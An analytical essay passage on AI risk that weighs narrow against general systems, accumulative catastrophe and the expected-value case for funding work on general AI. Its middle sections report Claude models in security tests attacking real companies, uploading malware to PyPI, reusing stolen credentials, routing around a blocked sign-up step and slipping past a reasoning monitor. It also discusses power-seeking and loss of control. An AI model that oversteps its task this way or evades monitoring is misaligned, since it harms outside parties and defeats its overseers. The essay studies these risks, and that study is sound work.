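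The four dimensions do not include generality, which needs a dimension of its own. The capabilities dimension runs from current systems to much more advanced ones. In 2020, a reader could take "more advanced" to mean roughly "more general", but a chatbot on sale today is both current and general. Narrow software that already exists could have lasting effects. If a government installs face recognition cameras to identify people at protests, the effects on political life could last for decades and reach millions of people. They would also be hard to measure, because there is no record of people who decided to stay at home.

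Certainty and severity can also both be high. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the evidence for each major risk separately from its severity. For criminal misuse, it finds both strong evidence of cyberattacks and fraud and substantial actual harm. The two ratings are not fully separate, however, because the growing number of incidents appears under both. A rise in reported frauds could mean that fraud is doing more damage, that people are reporting it more often, or both.

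### Catastrophes from narrow systems

There is evidence that narrow systems could also do catastrophic harm, which makes the distinction between strong and weak AI a weaker guide to severity. The best-known evidence comes from drug discovery. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) reported that software for designing medicines could propose poisons instead. The software belonged to Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that looks for treatments for rare and communicable diseases, and a conference on chemical and biological weapons prompted the work. The software proposed 40,000 molecules, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new substances predicted to be more toxic than VX. A program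 that only designs molecules is about as narrow as the systems in most lists of narrow AI.

Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the experiment showed how easily people could redirect such software, not that the new substances were toxic. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) adds that established chemical weapons remain easier to produce than new ones. Brackmann and two co-authors, who work at the Swiss laboratory that co-organises the conference, recall that 3D printing caused similar alarm there but has not so far developed as people feared.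 The experiment is therefore good evidence that a narrow system can have a dangerous ability, but weak evidence that this ability has made a chemical attack more likely.

Biology is a more serious concern because a pathogen can spread from person to person, so a small release could become a pandemic. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* defines biological AI models as models that learn from large amounts of biological data, such as genetic sequences and protein structures, rather than from ordinary language. They can already design working proteins that do not exist in nature, and they increasingly predict results that researchers once had to obtain in the laboratory. The abilities that help them design treatments could also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

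These tools are numerous and easy to obtain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis that found 1,107 of them in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. The analysts examined 57 leading tools in detail, and 61.5 per cent of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. That percentage comes from a small sample, but it suggests a practical problem, because developers cannot recall software that others have already downloaded.

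There is much less evidence that the tools have increased the danger in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that substantial uncertainty remains about how much AI raises biological and chemical risks overall. Making weapons still requires materials and laboratory work, and researchers struggle to measure how much an AI system would help an attacker. Biological design tools are therefore a current, mostly narrow technology that could cause extreme harm, though the evidence is uncertain.

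Someone could still defend the claim by broadening the definition of "general". Under the rule in the 2025 edition of the safety report, AlphaFold-3 counts as general-purpose, and so would some of the most worrying biological tools. But "general" would then include programs that cannot read a sentence or plan a journey, and the claim that only general systems are catastrophic would be of little use to a funder.

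Autonomous weapons are another counterexample. Prunkl and Whittlestone list the ethical issues these weapons raise among those usually called near-term. A drone that picks out and attacks one type of target needs no ability outside that task. The harm it can do depends on its explosives, how many other drones there are and who commands them. One faulty drone might kill a family, while an army that launched a hundred thousand drones, each no more intelligent than the first, could devastate a city. Gubrud's worry about machines that never resist orders also applies to narrow weapons.

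Many other catastrophes that people have imagined for narrow AI look less likely once we consider how people would respond. If someone built software that was extraordinarily good at manipulating people over video calls, its most valuable targets would be politicians and executives, who are also well placed to ban it and pay for detectors. An app as addictive as heroin would be a large public health problem, but most people avoid heroin because they know what it does, and they would probably learn to avoid the app too. If a single AI system ran a country's electricity supply, one fault could black out the country, but engineers can foresee that danger and have long experience of designing backups.

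These responses will not always be quick enough. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to the market and to one another. The episode is evidence that narrow systems can make an important service fragile in ways its operators miss, and that people can restore the service, at least when the failure is brief and the rest of society is working normally.

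Tyranny and war give more cause for concern. A dictator depends on many police, informers and soldiers, any of whom may change sides. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce the number needed, and if the group that had to stay loyal became small enough, the dictatorship might be very difficult to end. Narrow AI could also upset the balance between nuclear powers. Even a program that could only track submarines might lead a country to fire its submarine-based missiles first because it expected to lose them otherwise.

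In all of these cases, the catastrophe depends largely on people. A terrorist has to want a pandemic, or a government has to order the attack. Narrow AI can therefore make a catastrophe that people cause more likely or more severe, but it is hard to describe one that a narrow system would cause by itself against everyone's wishes.

Generality matters so much for loss of control because a system would need many different abilities to stay out of human control for long. It would have to obtain computing power and money, deal with people, notice attempts to stop it, and find another way when a plan failed. Nobody could train it for every obstacle in advance. A chess program can only choose chess moves, so it cannot copy itself to another computer or argue with someone who wants to switch it off.

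Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* mainly argues that narrow capabilities could cause a disaster long before AGI, but it accepts that loss of control relies on the existence of AGI. Loss of control may not require that much generality. A system that knew no biology and could not interpret a photograph might still be good enough at hacking, planning and persuasion to escape its operators. It would need considerable breadth, but perhaps much less than the ten full scores that *A Definition of AGI* requires.

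Transformer also uses "narrow" for abilities as well as for systems. One of its examples is the extreme flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which it says may have played a significant role in several suicides. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model with a dangerous ability in one area. Someone who hears that "narrow AI" caused the harm might look for a specialised program and overlook the chatbot.

### General systems and present harms

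Chatbots are also the clearest evidence that general systems already pose risks. In October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT hurts children and deceives adults, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states say that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it. They allege that ChatGPT then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had already sued in June and British Columbia in September, and there are dozens of private suits.

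OpenAI disputes the impression these allegations give. The company says that it has built protections for younger users that many other AI products lack, although "no system can be perfect". In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards and parental controls. The suits concern harm that the states say people have already suffered, and the product is a general-purpose system by any of the usual definitions.

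ChatGPT's generality helps explain how one product could lead to such different complaints. In one conversation, a teenager might ask for help with algebra, ask about a rash and then describe suicidal thoughts. A program that could only do algebra could not give bad advice about the rash or the suicidal thoughts. Generality isn't necessary for this kind of harm, however, since a chatbot built solely for companionship could also encourage users to hurt themselves.

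The lawsuits also show that a "limited" harm can be severe. Prunkl and Whittlestone's extremity dimension is mainly about scale, so by that measure the deaths of several chatbot users are a limited harm, even though the harm to their families is as severe as any could be. People who contrast catastrophic risks with limited ones should make clear that they are comparing the number of people affected, which is usually what they mean.

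Criminals also use general-purpose systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, all of which involved attempts to use Claude, its family of models. The operations fell into seven areas of harm, including hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. A narrow program would probably not attract such a variety of criminals.

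Existing general systems can also provide evidence about risks that people used to discuss mainly through thought experiments. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The testers gave each model a hacking exercise with a fictional scenario and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most software written in Python. Fifteen systems installed the software, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

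Anthropic had described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and judged them closer to operational failures than to model failures, mainly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. The company later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

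Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and to recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. These percentages are hard to apply to the real world because in the repeat the models correctly said that the environment was simulated.

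The incidents fall well short of loss of control. Each model worked alone on the exercise that its testers had set, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or avoid oversight. Anthropic's internal research model stopped attacking when it identified the target as real, although it usually carried on when researchers reran the episode. Most worryingly, Anthropic found that a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic is assessing its own products, and it has arranged for METR to investigate independently. But even by Anthropic's account, existing models have caused real harm that neither their makers nor their testers intended.

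### Catastrophe by accumulation

Harms that are limited individually might also add up. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, and the usual example is a superintelligent system that escapes control. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar, because each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor but together they may do irreversible damage.

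Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario called the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, by 2040 faked videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on facts. Household devices are easy to hack, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens closely. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, and people who no longer trust official information riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

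The scenario depends on how the problems interact. A country can usually survive a blackout, because banks can wait, neighbours can send electricity and people will follow instructions for a few days. It is much more dangerous if markets are already unstable and nobody believes the instructions. Kasirzadeh calls this a loss of resilience. Each disruption uses up some of society's capacity to absorb the next one, so the final shock can be fairly modest.

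In this pathway, severity depends less on generality than it does in the drug-discovery experiment. No single system has to be capable of causing a catastrophe, and the systems can be a mix of narrow and general ones, such as trading algorithms, surveillance tools and AI assistants. Kasirzadeh writes that her core argument holds whether the supposed danger comes from AGI or from a narrower system with extreme capabilities. If she is right, some work on present harms also addresses existential risk. Vredenburgh uses the distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, which criticises a model of AI catastrophe for considering too few of the ways one could happen.

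Some slow pathways to harm depend on generality. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a future in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and government because AI systems do the work in their place. Institutions that no longer need people's labour or consent gradually stop serving their interests. This requires AI that outperforms human experts in many connected fields, so it is a risk from very general systems even though it involves no sudden takeover.

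Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most of those economies and supply chains recovered. An accumulative collapse would count as existential only if the survivors could never reverse it, and the scenario gives less detail about why recovery would fail than about how the collapse would begin.

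The main doubt about the pathway is that people would notice what was happening and respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes the risks worse. In their accounts, for example, surveillance leads to resistance, which leads to more surveillance, but in real societies resistance sometimes ends it. Voters, courts, unions and rival companies all respond to new technology, and Jedlička thinks it implausible that a society would move towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

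This is a strong objection, though Jedlička overstates it a little. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the pathway allows for temporary recoveries, and she expects society's ability to correct itself to weaken as the damage builds up. But she does not show that it would weaken faster than people could strengthen it. The chatbot lawsuits are a small example of the kind of response Jedlička has in mind. People reported harm, states went to court, and OpenAI added safeguards for teenagers.

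It would be unwise to rely on such responses, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that industries such as aviation and nuclear energy learned to manage their hazards, but that this history shows only that improvement is possible, not that safeguards will be adequate in a particular case. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) gives a reason to expect slow responses. Harm from repeated daily use may develop without any single event that clearly breaks a rule, so it can attract less attention than a dramatic threat. A gradual loss of trust, for example, has no equivalent of the plane crash that leads to an inquiry within days.

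Accumulative risk is also difficult to test. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to monitor how harms combine and to look for warning signs, but she leaves open how to set the thresholds at which the harms would become critical. Without those thresholds, almost any harm could count as a step towards collapse, and a campaigner could call a minor nuisance "existential". The hypothesis gives good reason to study connections between harms, such as how faked videos affect a government's ability to manage a blackout, but no reason to assume that every present harm has an existential component.

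### What generality predicts

The table sorts cases by kind of system, whether the system already exists, and the scale of the harm. "Severe" means harm on the scale of mass deaths or worse, and "limited" means any smaller harm, however terrible for the people affected. All the severe cases are possible harms that have not occurred.

| Kind and date of system | Limited harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|
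| Narrow, present | Face recognition software leads police to arrest the wrong person | Terrorists use a biological design tool to develop a pathogen that causes a pandemic |
| Narrow, future | An app as addictive as heroin becomes a public health problem | A program that can track nuclear submarines leads a government to strike first |
| General, present | A chatbot encourages a user to self-harm | A chatbot helps a novice make a biological weapon |
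| General, future | An advanced office assistant deletes a company's accounts while trying to tidy its files | AI systems escape human control and nobody can regain it |

None of the cells is difficult to fill. The novice with a chatbot belongs in the present. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that major developers released some recent models with stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices create biological weapons. The office assistant is included because future general systems will also make ordinary mistakes. These mistakes may well cause most of the harm those systems do, even if most of the concern is about other harms.

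The table does not show how likely each case is, and its cells do not represent equal numbers of cases. There are many more documented cases of limited harm than plausible routes to mass death. A funder would therefore need separate estimates of the probability, scale and timing of each risk, which the row labels do not provide.

Knowing that a system is general does help predict other things, including that its harms will be varied and that testers are therefore more likely to miss something. For example, Anthropic says it had never tried a security exercise that combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

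Generality also affects how much skill the user needs. A biological design tool is most dangerous when its user knows enough biology to interpret the output and act on it. A general-purpose system can explain the output to someone without that knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI agents can now take instructions in ordinary language and operate biological AI tools and laboratory equipment. The narrow tool may supply the most dangerous ability while the general system makes it available to more people, so a team that studied only one kind of system could miss the risk of using them together.

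Finally, a general system is better at getting round obstacles. When Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with PyPI, it first looked for a way to pay for a phone number. That failed, so it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Conventional malware would probably have stopped at the first unexpected obstacle. The same persistence that helps an agent book a complicated journey is dangerous when the obstacle is a safeguard. Persistence also depends on the system's autonomy, so to assess the risk of loss of control, a funder needs to know how broad a system's abilities are, how freely it can act, and whether its operators can still stop it.

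## The argument for putting general AI first

A funder can accept that generality is a poor guide to the date, certainty and severity of harm, and still decide to put general AI first. The usual case for doing so depends on expected value, which here means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. It goes like this:

1. General AI could do irreversible harm to everyone.
2. The probability that it will do so is not negligible.
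3. Work done now can lower that probability.
4. Few people do this work.
5. So an extra unit of effort does more good there than on other risks from AI.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours defends a version of this argument in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*. It expects AI to replace human labour in the most valuable fields, including AI research, and thinks the resulting changes could be extremely fast. Risks from loss of control, new weapons and seizures of power by small groups might then arise at about the same time, leaving little time to respond. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a narrow tool could help someone make a pathogen, but focuses on broadly skilled systems because it thinks they are the most likely to transform society and create many extreme risks.

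The first premise usually refers to loss of control. According to 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, people will probably build advanced systems with long-term goals, these systems may seek power to reach those goals, and they could succeed in disempowering humanity. Survivors of most disasters can compensate victims and change the rules, but a disempowered humanity might not be able to do either.

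### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

The formula behind the argument comes from 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It multiplies three terms:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first term is scale, the second is solvability (often called "tractability"), and the third is neglectedness. The percentage of the problem solved is the denominator of the first term and the numerator of the second, so it cancels. The percentage increase in resources cancels in the same way between the second and third terms, leaving good done per extra dollar.

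Neglectedness matters because an extra $1 million increases funding by 10 per cent in a $10 million field but by 0.01 per cent in a $10 billion field. 80,000 Hours expects diminishing returns in most fields, since people tend to take the best opportunities first. Because the terms are multiplied together, a problem that nobody can do anything about scores zero, however large it is.

### A worked example

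Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that a funder has $10 million to spend and that general AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. Removing the whole risk would save 800 million lives in expectation, or 8 million for each 1 per cent of the risk removed. Suppose also that doubling the field's resources would remove 1 per cent of the risk. If the effect is proportional, each 1 per cent increase in resources removes 0.01 per cent. If the field now spends $100 million, each extra $1 million is a 1 per cent increase and saves 8 million × 0.01 × 1, or 80,000 lives in expectation. The whole $10 million would save 800,000.

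The funder could instead fix a narrow program that hospitals use to sort patients and that sometimes sends seriously ill people home. This would certainly save 200 lives. Work on general AI would save 4,000 times as many in expectation, but this result depends heavily on the assumed probability of catastrophe and the assumed effect of the $10 million. The table shows the expected number of lives saved under other assumptions.

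| Probability of catastrophe | $10 million removes 1/1,000 of the risk | Removes 1/100,000 | Removes 1/10,000,000 | Ranking flips at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800,000 | 8,000 | 80 | 1/4,000,000 |
| 1% | 80,000 | 800 | 8 | 1/400,000 |
| 0.1% | 8,000 | 80 | 0.8 | 1/40,000 |

The hospital program is the better choice if the research is expected to save fewer than 200 lives. The two options are equal when the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the share of the risk that the money removes, is 200 divided by 8 billion, or one in 40 million. A funder who thinks a catastrophe quite likely should still choose the hospital program if the research would achieve almost nothing, and one who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely should choose the research if it would work well.

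The ranking also depends on what else the money could fund. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, $10 million would save 2,000 people. With a 1 per cent risk and a reduction of 1/100,000, general AI would rank above the hospital program but below the bed nets. It would then be the top priority among AI risks but not the best use of the money.

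### Fragile probabilities

The second premise needs a probability, which nobody can get by counting past cases. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith instead divided the route to catastrophe into six claims about the years up to 2070, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out. The first three are that powerful AI agents will become possible and affordable, that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that aligned agents, which pursue the goals people intend, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. The other three are that some misaligned systems will seek power over people, that this power-seeking will grow until humanity as a whole is powerless, and that this outcome will be an existential catastrophe.

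Carlsmith first put the overall risk at roughly 5 per cent and raised this to more than 10 per cent a year later, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*. A reviewer using the same reasoning in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gave three of the steps probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent and estimated the overall risk at 77 per cent.

Other groups give lower figures. 80,000 Hours cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster. It also cites a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts gave an average 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, gave 0.38 per cent.

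The highest of these estimates is about 200 times the lowest, although they cover different outcomes and dates. This gap weakens the priority argument less than it might seem to. At the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, work on general AI would still beat the hospital program if the $10 million removed more than about 1/150,000 of the risk. Guesses about how much of the risk the work would remove could easily differ by more than a factor of 200.

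Thorstad's deeper criticism is that the reasoning behind the high estimates has a gap. Advocates infer that many AI systems will seek power because power is useful for many different goals. But a system might not pursue power even if it would be useful, or might pursue it only to a limited extent. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires that AI systems pursue power so far that they permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad finds that its defenders mostly support the weaker claim that power would be useful to those systems.

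Some defenders fill the gap with examples of training gone wrong. In one, an agent was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but doubts that they will become catastrophic. For example, a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. He also thinks that language models understand instructions too well to make the cruder mistakes. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

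That exchange tests what a model says when someone asks it a moral question. Claude Mythos 5 could presumably have explained why breaking into a stranger's database is wrong, but it broke into one anyway during its security test. The incident weakens Thorstad's reassurance about language models. It doesn't supply the step he says is missing, though, because nothing in it resembled a bid for lasting power.

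Other defenders rely on a mathematical proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, in a simple model of decision-making, most ways of assigning values to outcomes favour keeping options open, which an agent cannot do once it has been switched off. Thorstad objects that counting possible sets of values does not tell us which set training will produce. For example, he would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values on paper would describe a robber, but that does not mean he came close to becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would increase the number of criminal value sets without making him any more dangerous.

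These are good objections to particular arguments for danger, but they are not evidence of safety. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), which discusses fears that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, warns that a reassuring estimate may rest on flawed models. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure of an argument that puts the risk from AI at one in a billion, and would put it at one in 100 if the argument failed. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the argument is wrong. The one in 100 is also a guess, so a funder would do better to work with a range of probabilities and see whether the decision changes within it.

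### Tiny chances of huge stakes

Some advocates make the stakes much larger by counting everyone who might ever live. Nick Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which makes 10^16 future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

Thorstad argues in *Three mistakes* that such a cut is large. To have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving for a billion years, humanity would have to reduce its extinction risk to less than two in a million per century. Many people who emphasise these vast futures put the risk for this century at 15 to 20 per cent. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent in every century, humanity could expect about four more centuries, and Bostrom's 10^16 lives would shrink to 4 billion. Thorstad accepts that the number would stay large if the risk soon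 fell to a permanently low level. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* rejects his conclusion and cites an estimate of 10^52 future people.

Funders do not have to settle this dispute, because the worked example counted only people alive now. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to make a similar case to the American government. They propose a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They judge that it would cut the risk of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, and discounted because the benefits come later, this is worth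 $646 billion. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans alive today.

AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the package. By the same arithmetic, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of such a disaster during the decade by about one in 65,000. Passing this test would show that the work is worth its cost, but not that general AI should come first. Vaccine research and arms control pass it too.

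Even if only present lives count, the argument requires people to act on a small chance of making a difference. Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a minuscule chance of getting it seems to justify handing the wallet over. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* argues that this problem hardly applies to work on a risk of one in 10 or one in 100.

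That answer uses the wrong probability. As *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* explains, the relevant probability is the chance that your own contribution prevents the disaster. Imagine that God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to fix the result in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50 per cent, but you should keep your wallet because the stranger almost certainly can't influence the coin. The essay considers the chance of making a difference high enough in the case of AI, since most people are only a few introductions away from a politician or the head of a laboratory.

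A more convincing reply, from a reader of the essay, is that small contributions add up. If 10,000 people each lowered the risk by one in a million, the total reduction would be one percentage point. One of them might reasonably wonder whether to spend a career this way, but a government that can pay all 10,000 has much less reason to worry that its chance of making a difference is too small.

### People harmed now and possible victims

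Some critics object to making these decisions by arithmetic at all. Thorstad lists several moral views that would limit its use, including the view that pressing present duties, such as making amends for an injustice, come before any duty to people in the far future. A man arrested because of a faulty face match has a complaint against a particular police force, while nobody can yet make such a complaint about a future catastrophe.

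Part of this objection assumes that the catastrophe is far off. If it happened in 20 years, most of the people it killed would be alive today, quite possibly including the man the police arrested. But the police still owe him a remedy and cannot refuse it on the grounds that the money would do more expected good in a laboratory. The priority argument applies best to effort that people are free to direct, such as a donor's money or a graduate's career.

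The formula also needs a unit for "good done". The worked example counted lives, so it would have given a wrongful arrest no weight. 80,000 Hours prefers to measure wellbeing and invites people with other values to define scale differently. The formula doesn't determine how many wrongful arrests are as bad as one death, so someone still has to decide that.

### Whether early work will help, and how neglected it is

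The third premise fails if AGI is so different from today's systems that current research doesn't apply to it. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, rates the tractability of superintelligence misalignment as "near-zero", arguing that nobody can design ways to govern something that does not exist.

This was a more serious problem when researchers had only simple game-playing agents to study. They can now experiment on general systems that have misbehaved. In Anthropic's simulation of Mythos 5's break-in, newer Claude models did severe harm much less often than Mythos 5 did. But improvements like this may not carry over to much more capable models, and a funder cannot work out from them what share of the total risk another $10 million would remove. 80,000 Hours says that solvability is typically the hardest of the three terms to score, because it requires predictions.

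The work could also increase the risk. A commenter in *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* says that most people in AI safety think some respected projects in their own field increase the danger, but disagree about which ones. In one cell of the table, general AI work saves 800 lives. If the project has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by the expected amount and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected benefit falls to 160 lives, which is fewer than the hospital program saves.

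On the fourth premise, 80,000 Hours cites a 2025 analysis that counted 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI, though its own estimate is a few thousand. By comparison, it says the environmental group Nature Conservancy alone has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. The AI figures leave out indirect effort. AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products follow instructions, and some of that work may also make later systems safer. 80,000 Hours' framework accounts for this under solvability, since extra direct effort achieves less when others have already tried the promising approaches.

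*Against neglectedness* objects that small fields do not always offer the best returns, because some projects, like building a bridge, do little good until all the parts are in place. If controlling AGI is like this, the first thousand researchers might achieve less per person than the next ten thousand.

The way people define the problems can also bias the comparison. 80,000 Hours points out that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one, as malaria does next to global health. An advocate introduces the same bias by comparing the most promising research on loss of control with "the present harms of AI" as a whole. A fair comparison would be with the most promising project on present harms.

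### The objection that AGI is too far off

For years, people most often ignored the argument because they thought AGI was too distant to worry about. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell later replied that a better comparison would be planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

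Oren Etzioni supported the objection with a survey in 2016. He asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence, and 80 replied. None expected it within ten years, and 92.5 per cent said it was more than 25 years away or would never come. But as Dafoe and Russell replied, Bostrom's warning did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. A danger 30 years away can deserve attention now if preparing for it would take that long.

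The objection is much weaker in late 2026. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). The best models have also nearly mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but their abilities are still uneven. When the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026).

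Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal models are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in tests. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited internet access.

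It is less clear whether AI has begun to speed up its own development, as 80,000 Hours expects. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the errors OpenAI's base models make in predicting text have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. El Louadi's statement in November 2025 that progress had followed a smooth trend with no sign of acceleration is therefore out of date. The cause of the acceleration could be AI's own contribution, more computing power, better human ideas or some mixture. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind said that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress and that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

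### AI as a normal technology

Some sceptics accept that AI is improving quickly but expect its effects to arrive slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call normal although both changed the world. They treat improving AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products as separate processes. Adoption depends on how fast people, firms and laws can change, so they expect the largest economic effects to take decades. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric power, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

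Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a dangerously misaligned system would gain much power. They argue that an AI system would have to perform well on less important decisions before a company let it make important ones, and that a system that took instructions too literally would fail at that earlier stage. They would put less effort into controlling a hypothetical superintelligence and more into making society resilient to many kinds of harm.

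If adoption is slow, there will be more time to find and correct mistakes, which weakens the case for putting general AI first. 80,000 Hours accepts that physical work, shortages of computing power and slow institutions could hold back the transformation it expects. But it notes that ordinary general-purpose technologies have also had extreme effects. Over generations, the Industrial Revolution led to climate change and laid the groundwork for nuclear weapons.

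The security incidents exposed a weakness in the argument about gradual trust. Mythos 5 reached real companies' systems by accident, before it had earned anyone's trust. A system that behaves well in tests may also behave differently depending on whether its actions appear to have real consequences. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks gives little protection against a model that escapes from the lab during testing.

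### The Argument from Human Frailty

Another group of critics would rather work on people's failings than on AGI. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this position from comments in the media and call it the Argument from Human Frailty. By frailty they mean ordinary human limits, such as bias, forgetfulness, recklessness and selfishness, as well as the failings of organisations. Put simply, the argument is:

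1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If that is so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore, people can reduce existential risk from AI in this way.
4. There are already good reasons to reduce those frailties, whether or not AI poses an existential risk.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios involving AGI, superintelligence or an AI takeover.

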